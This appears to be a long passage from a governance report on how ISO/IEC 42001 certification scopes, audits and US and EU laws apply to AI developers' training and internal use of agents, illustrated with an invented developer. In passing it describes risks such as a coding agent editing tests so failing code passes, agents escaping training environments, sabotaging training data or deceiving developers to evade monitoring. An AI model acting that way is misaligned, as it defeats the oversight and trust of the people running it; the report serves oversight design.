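| Monitoring | Monitoring of the system and its performance (A.6.2.6) | Which behaviour to look for, and how quickly someone responds |
| Logs | Event logs, at least while the system is in use (A.6.2.8) | Which events to log and how long to keep the logs |
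| Incidents | A plan for telling users about incidents (A.8.4); a way for staff to report concerns (A.3.3) | What counts as an incident |

*Approval.* The guidance on A.9.2 gives required approvals as an example of what an organisation should consider, but does not specify any tests. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of its Claude Mythos Preview model before giving it to staff widely. A day is enough for many automated tests, but probably not for finding problems that appear only when an agent works on a long task. Wexcombe could therefore start with 40 engineers and add the rest after two weeks.

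*Intended use.* If Wexcombe describes the intended use only as "assisting engineers", almost nothing will count as a breach of A.9.4. It would be better to list the permitted tasks and the prohibited actions. Charnock and colleagues suggest actions a developer might prohibit, such as deploying code to production without human involvement, changing the model's own weights or using the chip clusters.

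Another difficulty with A.9.4 is that it concerns how people use the system. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to repair a failing program, and the agent instead edits the test so that the program passes. The engineer has used the agent as intended, but the agent has done something nobody asked for. Wexcombe should therefore describe what the agent may do as well as what staff may ask of it.

Annex A has no control that limits what an AI system can access. This is a serious gap for internal use, because developers often give their own agents far more access than they would give a customer's agents. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives examples such as reading proprietary code, changing experimental code and launching training runs. Staff may also be able to change an agent's standing instructions or connect it to other agents. Some staff use "helpful-only"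 models, which developers design to comply with any request.

Wexcombe has to add its own control here, as clause 6.1.3 allows. One useful rule is to give the agent its own account. If it works through an engineer's account, it can reach everything the engineer can, and the logs may not show which of them did what.

*Monitoring and logs.* A chart showing that 94% of the agent's changes pass their tests would satisfy a narrow reading of A.6.2.6, but the pass rate could be just as high if the agent were tampering with the tests. A.6.2.8 is more useful here than during training because the agent is now plainly in use, so Wexcombe must keep some logs. An auditor may also want records of how people supervise the agent. Gierl expects auditors to ask first for escalation paths, records of overrides and the procedures staff use to review an AI system's decisions. For a coding agent, the override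 records could be a list of the changes that engineers rejected.

Wexcombe also needs to know whether the monitoring works. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and security for internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A.6.2.6 does not require a test of this kind.

*Incidents.* Control A.8.4 covers telling users about incidents, and the coding agent's users are Wexcombe's own staff. If the agent damages another company's server, Wexcombe could satisfy A.8.4 by messaging its 1,100 engineers and researchers, without telling the server's owner. Control A.8.3 requires a way for outsiders to report harm, but the owner can use it only after finding out whose agent was responsible.

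*Changes.* Engineers may retrain the agent on company code every week and keep connecting it to new tools. No single change looks significant enough for a new risk assessment under clause 8.2, but Kwon and Casper warn that many small changes can add up to a much more capable system. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a developer reassess an internal system when it becomes more capable, loses safeguards or gets a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. One new tool would not normally be enough. If the change undermines the developer's earlier argument that the system was safe, the developer would issue a new report within 14 days. Otherwise it would report every three months, in case small changes have accumulated.

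Wexcombe could combine these decisions in one control:

> **W.4 Internal use of unreleased models.** Before anyone gives an unreleased model to more than 50 staff, the test team must report on its dangerous capabilities and its behaviour as an agent, and the chief risk officer must sign a use record. The record must list the permitted tasks, the prohibited actions, and every system the agent can read, change or run. The agent must have its own accounts, with no rights beyond those listed in the record. The security team must log every command, review each alert within one working day, and try to defeat the monitoring every three months. The use record expires after three months, or earlier if the agent gets a more capable model, fewer safeguards or wider permissions.

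An auditor could test much of W.4 by comparing the list in the use record with the rights that the agent's accounts actually have.

### The case for governing internal use separately

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing before public release. Such testing suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. Tests run after staff have started using the model are too late to prevent harm from that earlier use. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It compares them with researchers who study dangerous pathogens and need strong security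 long before anyone releases a product.

The safety organisation Apollo Research made a related argument in its April 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. According to the summary in its *All Governances Papers*, a developer that uses its best models internally can automate the work of scarce researchers while staying out of sight of competitors and outside overseers. The most advanced systems may then exist first, or only, inside companies. The report warns that governments have less and less time to set up oversight.

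Theft is the weakest of METR's three reasons for special controls on *use*. METR acknowledges in a footnote that the risk begins once the trained weights exist, so taking the agent away from staff would not remove it. Delaney and colleagues think stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one. Theft is a good reason to protect checkpoints whether or not anyone is using them.

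The danger from the model's own behaviour is a much better reason. A faulty chat assistant can give a customer bad code, but a faulty internal agent could alter the training data or the tests for the next model. Delaney and colleagues also point out that such sabotage could be hard to detect and could compound over time.

Internal use carries less risk from anonymous users than public use does, because the developer knows its employees and controls their computers. Kwon and Casper describe this as a reason why companies accept fewer safeguards internally. However, internal use does not reduce the risk from an agent that takes harmful actions by itself, and the fewer safeguards and wider permissions may cancel part of the benefit.

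Delaney and colleagues offer a more careful version of the reply. They argue that a developer need only show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems. They group the evidence under means (could the model do harm?), motive (is it inclined to?) and opportunity (would anyone stop it?). Wexcombe could use the same headings in its risk assessment under clause 6.1.2. It should not rely for long on the argument that the agent lacks the means, because that argument gets weaker with every new model.

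The two 2026 papers on reporting also define internal use differently. Delaney and colleagues focus on systems riskier than anything the developer has released. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it.

The second definition is safer for a scope statement. If a scope covered only "internal use of unreleased models", the coding agent would no longer be covered when Wexcombe released the model, even though it could still access the training code. Wexcombe's company-wide statement avoids this because it covers all use of AI systems and mentions unreleased models only as an example. A developer that wants a narrower scope could write "use of AI systems to build, train or test models".

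### How developers' practice has changed

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Delaney and colleagues report that this period has since shortened. METR, for example, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, although OpenAI may have used it internally for longer. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. It then gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to release it generally, because the model could find and exploit software flaws. A certification scope that starts at general release would not cover a model like this.

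Developers also disclose more than they used to. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Anthropic publishes risk reports, including one from August 2026 that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR, an outside organisation, examine their most capable internal models for its first review of internal deployment across companies. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites the review's estimate that these models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones.

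These reports could be useful to an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, but they do not replace an audit. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly verify a report on internal use without access to the models and their surrounding infrastructure.

### Californian and New York law

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, deals with internal use directly. Its main duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risk, which is the risk that one incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

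The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages such risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights and how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 does not define "extensively". Giving an agent to 1,100 engineers would surely qualify, but a pilot with 40 might not.

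The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. No injury is required, and a coding agent used only internally could cause such an incident.

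California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. When Wexcombe gives the coding agent to its engineers, it deploys the agent in ISO's sense but does not trigger this requirement.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same provisions. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers must report an incident within 72 hours. They must also submit summaries every three months, unless the state office agrees to a different schedule.

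Neither law would apply to Wexcombe yet, because its new model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, half the threshold, and the company has never trained a larger one. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such threshold, so an AI management system (AIMS) can cover a capable agent that neither law covers.

### Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is lower, and Wexcombe's model exceeds it. But Pistillo calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal deployment.

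Recital 97 is the passage closest to an exemption. Recitals explain an EU law but do not create duties by themselves. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use does not affect people's rights. Wexcombe might fail the first condition, because its engineers use the agent to build and repair the assistant.

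The next sentence of the recital weakens Wexcombe's position further, because it provides that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A developer can hardly rely on the exemption for such a model.

However, the duties for general-purpose models start when the developer places a model on the market, and Wexcombe has not sold this one. Pistillo's most persuasive argument that the duties could still apply relies on another part of recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Own use in the EU counts as putting into service, so on this argument Wexcombe's model would come under the Act once staff in Dublin started using the agent. Kwon and Casper reach a similar conclusion about most models in operational use inside companies.

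The opposing argument is also reasonable. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, while for AI systems it also mentions putting into service. Wexcombe could also cite the Act's exclusion of pre-market research models, but that exclusion is easier to defend for an experiment than for an agent that 1,100 people use in their daily work.

### Whether a developer can still leave internal use out

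These duties belong among the issues and interested parties' requirements that a developer considers when it sets the scope, even if it is uncertain whether they apply. Wexcombe can therefore list recital 97 without first settling the legal argument. If internal use is in scope, control A.8.5 also requires the developer to document its duties to report information about the system. For a developer that SB 53 covers, those duties would include the summaries and the incident deadlines.

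The laws do not require anyone to include internal use in an AIMS. A developer could reasonably justify excluding it by explaining that its safety team already manages this risk under the framework that California requires, and that a second set of procedures would add little. This justification depends on the quality of the safety team's work, which an auditor who accepts the exclusion will not examine.

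A developer that submits summaries to California of catastrophic risk from internal use cannot credibly claim that internal use is irrelevant to its AIMS, or that including it would mean starting from nothing. The developer already needs a documented approach and someone responsible for following it.

SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates international standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an obvious one to mention. If the framework cites a certificate that covers only customer services next to a passage on internal use, readers may think that an outside firm has audited the controls on internal use. The law prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The developer can avoid the problem by quoting the scope statement wherever it mentions the certificate.

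The best legal argument for including internal use is that certification would partly make up for a weakness in the laws. Kwon and Casper object that California and New York receive summaries without the underlying evaluation data and cannot independently verify them. If internal use is in scope, a certification body can examine some of the underlying records, such as the agent's permissions and the alerts that staff reviewed. However, the certification body works for the developer and does not report to the state, so the regulator still sees only the summary.

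A company can most easily defend leaving internal use out of the certification's scope if its staff use only its released models, under the same safeguards as customers, and never use them to build or train other models. Wexcombe's coding agent meets none of these conditions because it is unreleased, runs under different safeguards, and is used to build or train other models.

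## How a certification body must check the scope

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a developer choose a narrow scope, but a certification body does not have to accept it. Certification bodies must follow two standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, which include something close to a minimum scope, while clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 does not. The checklist from NABCB in India reproduces much of both standards.

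### Significant processes and risks

Under clause 9.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body must ensure that the certification scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". The clause does not explain "significant" or "relevant", and the phrase "the AI system" makes sense only if somebody has already chosen one.

Suppose Wexcombe, the invented developer, applies for a certificate with its services scope, which excludes training. Training largely determines how the assistant answers, so few processes seem more relevant to the assistant. Wexcombe could reply that a scope cannot include every relevant process. A bank that builds a chatbot on a purchased model cannot bring the vendor's training runs into its own scope, and Wexcombe could argue that its training unit is likewise a vendor if only the product unit counts as the organisation.

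The reply works for the bank, which has no control over the vendor's work, but it is much weaker for Wexcombe, which does the training itself. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires an applicant to describe its operations, functions and relationships, so the certification body should know about the training unit before the audit begins. The services scope may conform to ISO/IEC 42001, but a certification body that applies clause 9.1.3 carefully should ask Wexcombe to widen the scope.

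How far the certification body's check should go depends on the activity. The ratings below are based on an interpretation of the clause in which the assistant is the AI system.

| Activity | Case for inclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the model on sale | Very strong | It changes the assistant directly |
| Original training of that model | Strong | It shaped the assistant, though only records remain to audit |
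| Training of the successor | Strong once Wexcombe plans to put it in the assistant | It produces the assistant's next version |
| Coding agent's work on the assistant | Strong | The agent changes software that customers rely on |
| Large research model | Weak, unless it generates data or scores for a certified model | It has no other link to the assistant |
| Throwaway experiments | Very weak | Their results may never reach a product |

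How the scope applies to the successor depends largely on whether "the AI system" means the assistant or the particular model inside it. Customers will still use something called the Wexcombe Assistant after the model changes, which favours the first meaning. Once the training process is in scope, Wexcombe has to assess the risks of that process under clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. These include an agent's escape from a training environment, even though that is not obviously a risk to the assistant.

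Capability research mostly stays outside the scope. A method becomes relevant when the training team adopts it for the successor, but the clause gives a certification body little reason to demand that the scope include the 1,200 experiments that Wexcombe runs in a month. The clause also doesn't cover a large research model merely because the model is dangerous, since the test is relevance to a certified system and a dangerous model may have no connection to one.

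Enforcing the clause is awkward because it binds the certification body, not the developer. Auditors must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement. Clause 4.3 requires Wexcombe only to consider its issues, so a narrow scope may break no rule that applies to it. The certification body's best remedy is to decline the application and give its reasons, but Wexcombe could then try another firm. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits certification bodies from letting commercial pressure compromise their impartiality, but their clients still pay their fees.

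Two other rules help a little. Each audit report must contain a conclusion on whether the certification scope is appropriate, which the accreditation body's assessors can then check. The certification body may also discuss the scope with the client before the audit, but it may not recommend specific solutions. It can tell Wexcombe that the services scope leaves out too much, but Wexcombe has to redraw the boundary itself.

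According to the last sentence of Clause 9.1.3, the statement of applicability (SoA) "defines the scope of certification", which is odd because an SoA lists controls, not activities. The sentence still gives customers a reason to ask for the SoA, and the certificate must identify the version it is based on. If that version excludes the development controls because "another unit trains the model", a customer can learn of the exclusion and the reason for it, which may not appear in the scope statement.

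### A cluster that serves customers and trains models

Under clause 9.2.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body must ensure that the AI management system (AIMS) addresses its interfaces with services or activities that are not entirely within scope, and that the client's risk assessment includes those interfaces. The clause gives the example of an organisation that shares IT or telecommunication systems with other organisations.

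Suppose Wexcombe has one cluster of 60,000 chips. During the day, 25,000 of them run the assistant and the API, and the rest train the next model. At night, when fewer customers are awake, the scheduling software moves 10,000 chips from the services to training. Both kinds of work use the same storage and network, and some administrators can log in to everything.

Under the services scope, Wexcombe would have to assess at least these risks:

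- A training job takes chips that the assistant needs, and customers lose the service.
- An agent in reinforcement learning gets out of its environment and reads customers' conversations.
- Someone who has broken into the training side, where researchers have wide permissions, replaces the model that customers use.
- Confidential customer data remains in a chip's memory or on a disk when the scheduler hands the machine to a training job.

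The main rule in the clause covers any activity that is partly outside the scope, and sharing facilities with "other organizations" is only an example. Wexcombe might object that the example does not fit because its cluster has one owner. But if the product unit is the organisation for the purposes of the certificate, the training unit is outside that organisation. Wexcombe cannot sensibly exclude the training unit when it draws the boundary and then treat it as part of the same organisation when it assesses the interface.

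An auditor can test the interface by comparing administrators' access rights with what their jobs require, asking an engineer to try to reach customer data from a training machine, and checking what the scheduler erases before it reassigns a chip. Some of this evidence is also relevant to training safety, because a barrier that keeps an agent away from customer data may also keep it out of other systems.

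But the interface rule covers only what can cross the boundary. Even a perfect interface assessment could miss an agent that goes straight from the training environment to another company's server without touching the customer services. An intruder who enters through the API and steals the next model's parameters is harder to classify. The intruder has used the interface, so a careful auditor would expect the assessment to include that risk, although the loss occurs outside the certified scope.

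The life-cycle scope includes the training side, so the certification body would instead look at the interface with the capability researchers, who run experiments on the same chips but remain outside the scope. With the company-wide scope, the remaining interfaces are with outsiders, such as a cloud company that rents extra machines to Wexcombe.

### Access to confidential material

A wider scope achieves little if the auditors cannot see the work. Before the certification audit, the certification body must ask the client whether it will withhold any confidential or sensitive information about the AIMS, such as source code, raw data or records of how well the controls work (ISO/IEC 42006, clause 8.4.2). If the certification body concludes that it cannot audit the AIMS adequately without this information, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access.

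Wexcombe could reasonably withhold some information. To check that two managers signed a launch record before training began, an auditor needs the record and the job log, but not the training code. To check that a model stayed below the limit on a capability test, the auditor needs the result, and perhaps a repeat of the test, but not the list of data sources. If Wexcombe withholds the test results, the certification body should refuse to go ahead, because the auditor would know that Wexcombe has a control but not whether anyone follows it.

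The client and the certification body must agree on safeguards for trade secrets in their contract. For example, auditors could read sensitive records on Wexcombe's own computers and take no copies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 separately requires clients to arrange access to all processes, areas, records and staff for the purposes of certification. Under these two rules, a developer can negotiate how auditors handle documents, but it has almost no room to keep them out of its research building if it wants the certificate to cover research.

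Normal audit conditions make it easier to conceal something from an auditor than from a colleague in the same office. Auditors agree the dates with the client in advance, the client may object to individual team members, and a guide accompanies each auditor unless the team leader and the client agree otherwise. The certification body can conduct short-notice or unannounced audits to investigate a complaint or respond to a change, but these are exceptions.

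### What the auditors have to know

Clause 7.2.2.2 of ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have education or training equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of training that includes AIMS audits. The auditor also needs experience of auditing management systems, but these can be systems for quality or information security. A person who spent a year on a bank's fraud detection software could meet these minimums without ever having seen a reinforcement learning environment.

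The requirements for the whole team are stricter. Under clause 7.1.2, the certification body must define the knowledge the team needs for the client and its technical areas, such as natural language processing or healthcare. Together, the auditors must be competent to cover the scope and know processes such as machine learning. A wider scope therefore requires a more competent team. Two auditors who understand customer services might be enough for the services scope, but someone on the team for the life-cycle scope should be able to tell whether a training environment is isolated.

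The examples of technical areas are a poor guide to what an auditor needs to know here. "Natural language processing" describes a chat assistant reasonably well, but it does not indicate that the auditor should know how an agent might defeat its monitoring. A certification body could define "training of general-purpose models" as a separate technical area, though the clause does not clearly require this.

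The certification body may also bring in technical experts, who advise the auditors but cannot act as auditors. It may contract them individually, but ISO/IEC 42006 does not permit it to outsource the audit. If it lacked the necessary knowledge, it could hire a specialist in model security for a week, but could not hand the research part of the audit to an organisation such as METR.

A transitional rule lowers the requirements for audit team leaders. Normally, a leader must have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits can count instead. The rule is understandable, because few people could have audited an AIMS when the standard was new. But it also means that in 2026 the person leading an audit at a frontier developer may be leading an AIMS audit for the first time.

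### Audit time for the three scopes

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 governs how long an audit must take. The standard's contents list (ISO/IEC, 2025) marks the annex as normative, so certification bodies must follow it. According to the headings in the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), the calculation starts from the number of people involved in AI life cycle processes and is then adjusted for other factors. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) adds that it also depends on the client's role.

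Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* reproduces part of the table. A provider with 126 to 175 people needs 9 auditor days, a producer 13, and a client with multiple roles 17.5. Contractors count in proportion to their hours, as do employees who spend part of their time on AI. Support staff may also count if their work affects the AIMS.

All three of Wexcombe's scopes are far beyond 175 people, where Sensiba's table ends. A rough extrapolation is still possible. Between the band for 66 to 85 people and the one for 126 to 175, the headcount about doubles. The time rises by 1.5 days for a provider and 2.5 days for a client with multiple roles. If every further doubling added as much, Wexcombe's initial audit would take roughly this long before any adjustments:

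| Scope | Roles counted | People, at most | Auditor days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Provider only | 750 | 12 |
| Services | Provider and user | 750 | 23 |
| Life cycle | Multiple | 1,330 | 25 |
| Company-wide | Multiple | 2,000 | 26 |

These are estimates, not figures from the standard, but the pattern should be fairly robust because audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. Adding the capability researchers and the coding agent to the life-cycle scope would take about one more auditor day. Complexity could raise that, and the researchers would also have to spend time on the audit, but auditor fees are a poor reason to leave research out.

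A client's roles affect the size of the audit far more than its headcount does. If the certification body treats Wexcombe's product unit as only a provider, the audit is half the size it would be for a client with multiple roles. A developer that wants a cheap certificate therefore has a reason to describe itself as only a provider. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit programme to identify the client's roles, so the certification body has to decide for itself what they are.

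Twenty-five days comes to about nine minutes for each of the 1,330 people in the life-cycle scope, and the auditors also have to write their report in that time. They can therefore examine only a small part of a large developer's work.

### Sampling

Auditors obtain their evidence by "appropriate sampling", and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to tell the client that this leaves some uncertainty. The amount of uncertainty depends on how they choose the sample.

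Wexcombe's capability research amounts to 720 projects a year if every month resembles May. Suppose four of these projects broke the rules on outside connections. If the auditors pick 20 projects at random, they have only about an 11% chance of including any of the four. But projects with outside access belong in the highest tier, which contains 36 of the 720. If the four are registered correctly, auditors who examine all 36 will include them. If a team put its project in too low a tier, the auditors would have to find it by comparing network logs with the project register.

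Large training runs are easier to check because Wexcombe starts only a few a year. The auditors can check every launch record, so they have no good reason to sample.

A certification body may visit a sample of a client's sites if they all do the same kind of work, as with forty identical shops. Sampling is not appropriate where the activities differ, so if Wexcombe supports customers from Leeds and trains models in Dublin, the auditors cannot rely on a visit to Leeds to assess the work in Dublin.

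### Changes between audits

The yearly surveillance audits do not have to cover the full system. Schellman describes them as abbreviated reviews that focus on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. The scope comes under clause 4, so auditors may give it little attention between full audits. However, they must review changes and include a conclusion on the scope in their report.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to have an enforceable arrangement under which a developer reports "without delay", rather than at the yearly visit, any change that may affect the developer's ability to meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. Examples include changes in key managers, the scope of operations under the management system, and major processes.

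If Wexcombe has the company-wide scope and gives a new agent to 1,100 people, it should probably report this as a major change in its processes. But it could argue that the agent only replaces an older one and that its existing procedures cover both. It is even less clear whether Wexcombe should report the start of a larger training run, because it may follow the same process with more chips. The certification body can avoid these arguments by listing in the contract the events that Wexcombe must report, such as any training run above a stated amount of computation and any internal use of a new model by more than 50 people.

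If Wexcombe wants to extend its certificate from the services scope to the life-cycle scope, it has to apply. The certification body then decides what further audit work is needed and may do it during a surveillance visit. Until the body grants the extension, the certificate does not cover training, even if the training unit has followed the standard for months.

The certification body must also remove part of the certified work from the scope if that part persistently or seriously fails the requirements. For example, a developer whose research unit kept ignoring its controls could lose research from the certificate and keep the rest. A reader who saw only the new certificate might think the scope had always been that narrow, so it is worth asking whether earlier versions covered more.

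### Claims about the certificate

Under clause 8.3.4 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body must bind the client by contract not to imply that the certification applies to activities outside its scope, or that the certification body has certified a product or process. If Wexcombe held only the services scope, it would break the first rule by saying "Our certified AI management system governs how we train and deploy models". Saying "ISO/IEC 42001 certifies that our models are safe" would break the second rule under any scope.

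The sentence "Wexcombe is ISO/IEC 42001 certified" is harder to judge because it does not mention any activity. Under the services scope, it is probably acceptable on the assistant's sales page but not beside a description of how Wexcombe secures unreleased models.

The certification body has to act on misleading claims. It can ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publish the violation or go to court. The description of the scope on the certificate must also not be misleading or ambiguous. This is a good reason to reject "development of the assistant" if the parties disagree about whether that includes training the model. Anyone who doubts a claim can ask the certification body for the certificate's scope and status, which it must normally provide, and can complain if the claim goes beyond what the certificate covers.

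### Certificates issued before ISO/IEC 42006

Some certificates were issued before ISO/IEC 42006 introduced the rule on significant processes and risks. The American accreditation body ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*, but ISO/IEC 42006 was not published until 7 July 2025. Certification bodies that issued certificates during those eighteen months had ISO/IEC 17021-1 and, in some countries, a draft of the new standard to work from.

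Accreditation bodies then moved at different speeds:

- Japan's ISMS-AC (2026) began accrediting certification bodies on 8 July 2025, the day after publication, and accredited the first two in January 2026.
- India applied the draft until the final text came out, under NABCB's criteria.
- In Britain, UKAS was still assessing its first group of seven certification bodies in September 2025. BSI became the first to receive UKAS accreditation, as ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported that November.
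- Italy's accreditation body confirmed in February 2026, in Accredia's *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026), that certification bodies must meet ISO/IEC 42006 as well as ISO/IEC 17021-1.
- ANAB now lists the 2025 standard among its requirements, but ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* gives no date by which certification bodies had to adopt it.

There does not appear to be a common international deadline. In information security, by contrast, accreditation and certification bodies had to complete the move to the 2024 edition of the corresponding auditors' standard by 31 March 2026, according to IAF.

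A certificate issued in June 2025 can run until June 2028, so the certification body may never have checked its original scope against clause 9.1.3. But certification bodies that have adopted ISO/IEC 42006 must also follow it in surveillance audits, so their auditors should have noticed any serious omission in 2026. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The absence of that statement is a small clue that the certification body may have applied other rules at its latest audit, and a reason to ask which ones.

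### Embedded assessors and the Illinois audits

Some developers now give outside evaluators far more access than a certification audit normally involves. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

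OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

If each of METR's six people spent only one day a week at Anthropic, they would work a total of more than 250 days a year there, about ten times the estimate for Wexcombe's whole initial audit. They could also watch a training run while it happened, whereas an ISO auditor usually reads about it months later. They can also tell the public what they found. A certification body gives its report to the client and may not disclose other information about the client without written consent, unless the law or the rules of certification require it.

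Certification has some advantages over this arrangement. The certification body applies published requirements and can suspend the certificate if the developer does not correct a serious failure, and an accreditation body checks the certification body's competence. The certification body also examines matters that an evaluator of dangerous capabilities might ignore, such as whether managers reviewed last year's incidents. Embedded assessors can have narrow scopes too. If their agreement covered only the monitoring of internal agents, the public would learn nothing from their work about the theft of checkpoints, however good their access was.

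If METR published a finding that Wexcombe's agents could evade their monitoring, a certification body would have good reason to examine the monitoring at its next visit, or to visit sooner. It would still have to gather its own evidence, and it could act only if the agents were within the certificate's scope or connected to something that was.

Both arrangements depend on the developer's agreement. Illinois went further by adopting SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These developers will not be able to avoid an audit by declining certification. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not meet the duty, especially if it covers only customer services, because the law and the certificate may not concern the same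 activities. A developer that widens its certificate's scope to training and internal use in 2027 would at least have a year of audited records on them before the first Illinois audit.

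## What the certificates of AI developers say they cover

Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, IBM, Microsoft and Cohere all list an ISO/IEC 42001 certification. None of them publicly states whether its certification covers training runs, capability research or staff use of unreleased models, though IBM's description of its scope comes close to naming training runs.

These descriptions come from announcements and compliance pages. The certificates may use different words, so anyone who needs a firm answer about what a certificate covers has to get the document. Most of the companies keep it in a customer portal or refer readers to a database.

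### How to read a certificate

1. *Holder.* Find the company or unit that holds the certificate, and check whether the people who train the models work for it. In a large group they may belong to another division.
2. *Scope statement.* Read the verbs and nouns separately. Verbs such as "develop" or "support" give the activities, and nouns give the systems. Then look for phrases that narrow both, such as "limited to".
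3. *Roles.* Look for "producer" if training matters to you, and for "user" if internal use does.
4. *Sites.* Compare the addresses with the places where the training and research teams work. Ask for every page, because certificates can be long. EY CertifyPoint (2025) issued one to Google under ISO/IEC 27001 that runs to seven pages.
5. *Statement of applicability (SoA).* Note the version and ask for that one. A newer version may contain controls that no auditor has examined.
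6. *Dates.* Compare the dates of first certification, current issue and expiry with the date the activity began. A certificate can cover a coding agent that staff started using last month, but the auditors won't have seen it.
7. *Accreditation.* Check that an accreditation body recognises the certification body for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular, and under which rules. For example, IAS (2026) lists both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006 in its accreditation of Mastermind, the firm that certified Microsoft. That document took effect on 21 July 2026, so it does not settle which rules Mastermind followed in 2025.

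A certificate that A-LIGN (2025) issued to Automation Anywhere, a seller of software for automating office work, shows why the second step needs care. The scope includes "custom homegrown models" as well as language models from other companies. The homegrown models appear in a list of products and services "delivered to AAI customers", so the scope does not clearly cover all of the company's training. The company could reasonably argue that training a model for a customer product is in scope. It would have a much weaker argument for an experimental model that it deleted, or for a tool that only its own staff use.

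The certificate of ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, has a scope "limited to" the AI management system (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI, including tools that "leverage internally developed and third-party AI models". This clearly covers the tools, but whether it also covers ServiceNow's development of its own models depends on how broadly one reads "supporting".

### Anthropic's certificate

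Anthropic (2025) announced its certification on 13 January 2025. Schellman issued the certificate under accreditation from ANAB. Anthropic said the certified framework includes processes to ensure that AI systems are "designed, developed, and deployed" responsibly, and "rigorous testing and monitoring" to verify that they behave as intended.

This language suits a producer much better than a company that only runs a service. Anthropic sells models that it trains itself, so it would be hard to describe how it designs and develops its AI systems without including training. The certificate probably covers at least some of that training, but an announcement is weak evidence for the wording of a scope statement. It is even weaker evidence that the certificate covers experiments with throwaway models or staff use of unreleased ones.

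Anthropic's other descriptions do not resolve this. Its help page on certifications lists ISO/IEC 42001, but the page applies only to commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and refers users of the consumer plans to another page. That could mean that the certificate covers only commercial products, or equally that Anthropic sorts its help pages by type of customer. A list of Anthropic's voluntary commitments has separate entries for external certifications, pre-deployment testing and research on emergent risks. This does not show that the testing is outside the certificate, since one activity can serve two commitments.

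There are several places to look for the exact scope statement:

- Anthropic's Trust Center, where the company says it has put the certificate. This is the best source.
- Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*, which people can search by company, certificate number or standard. It is useful for checking that a certificate is valid.
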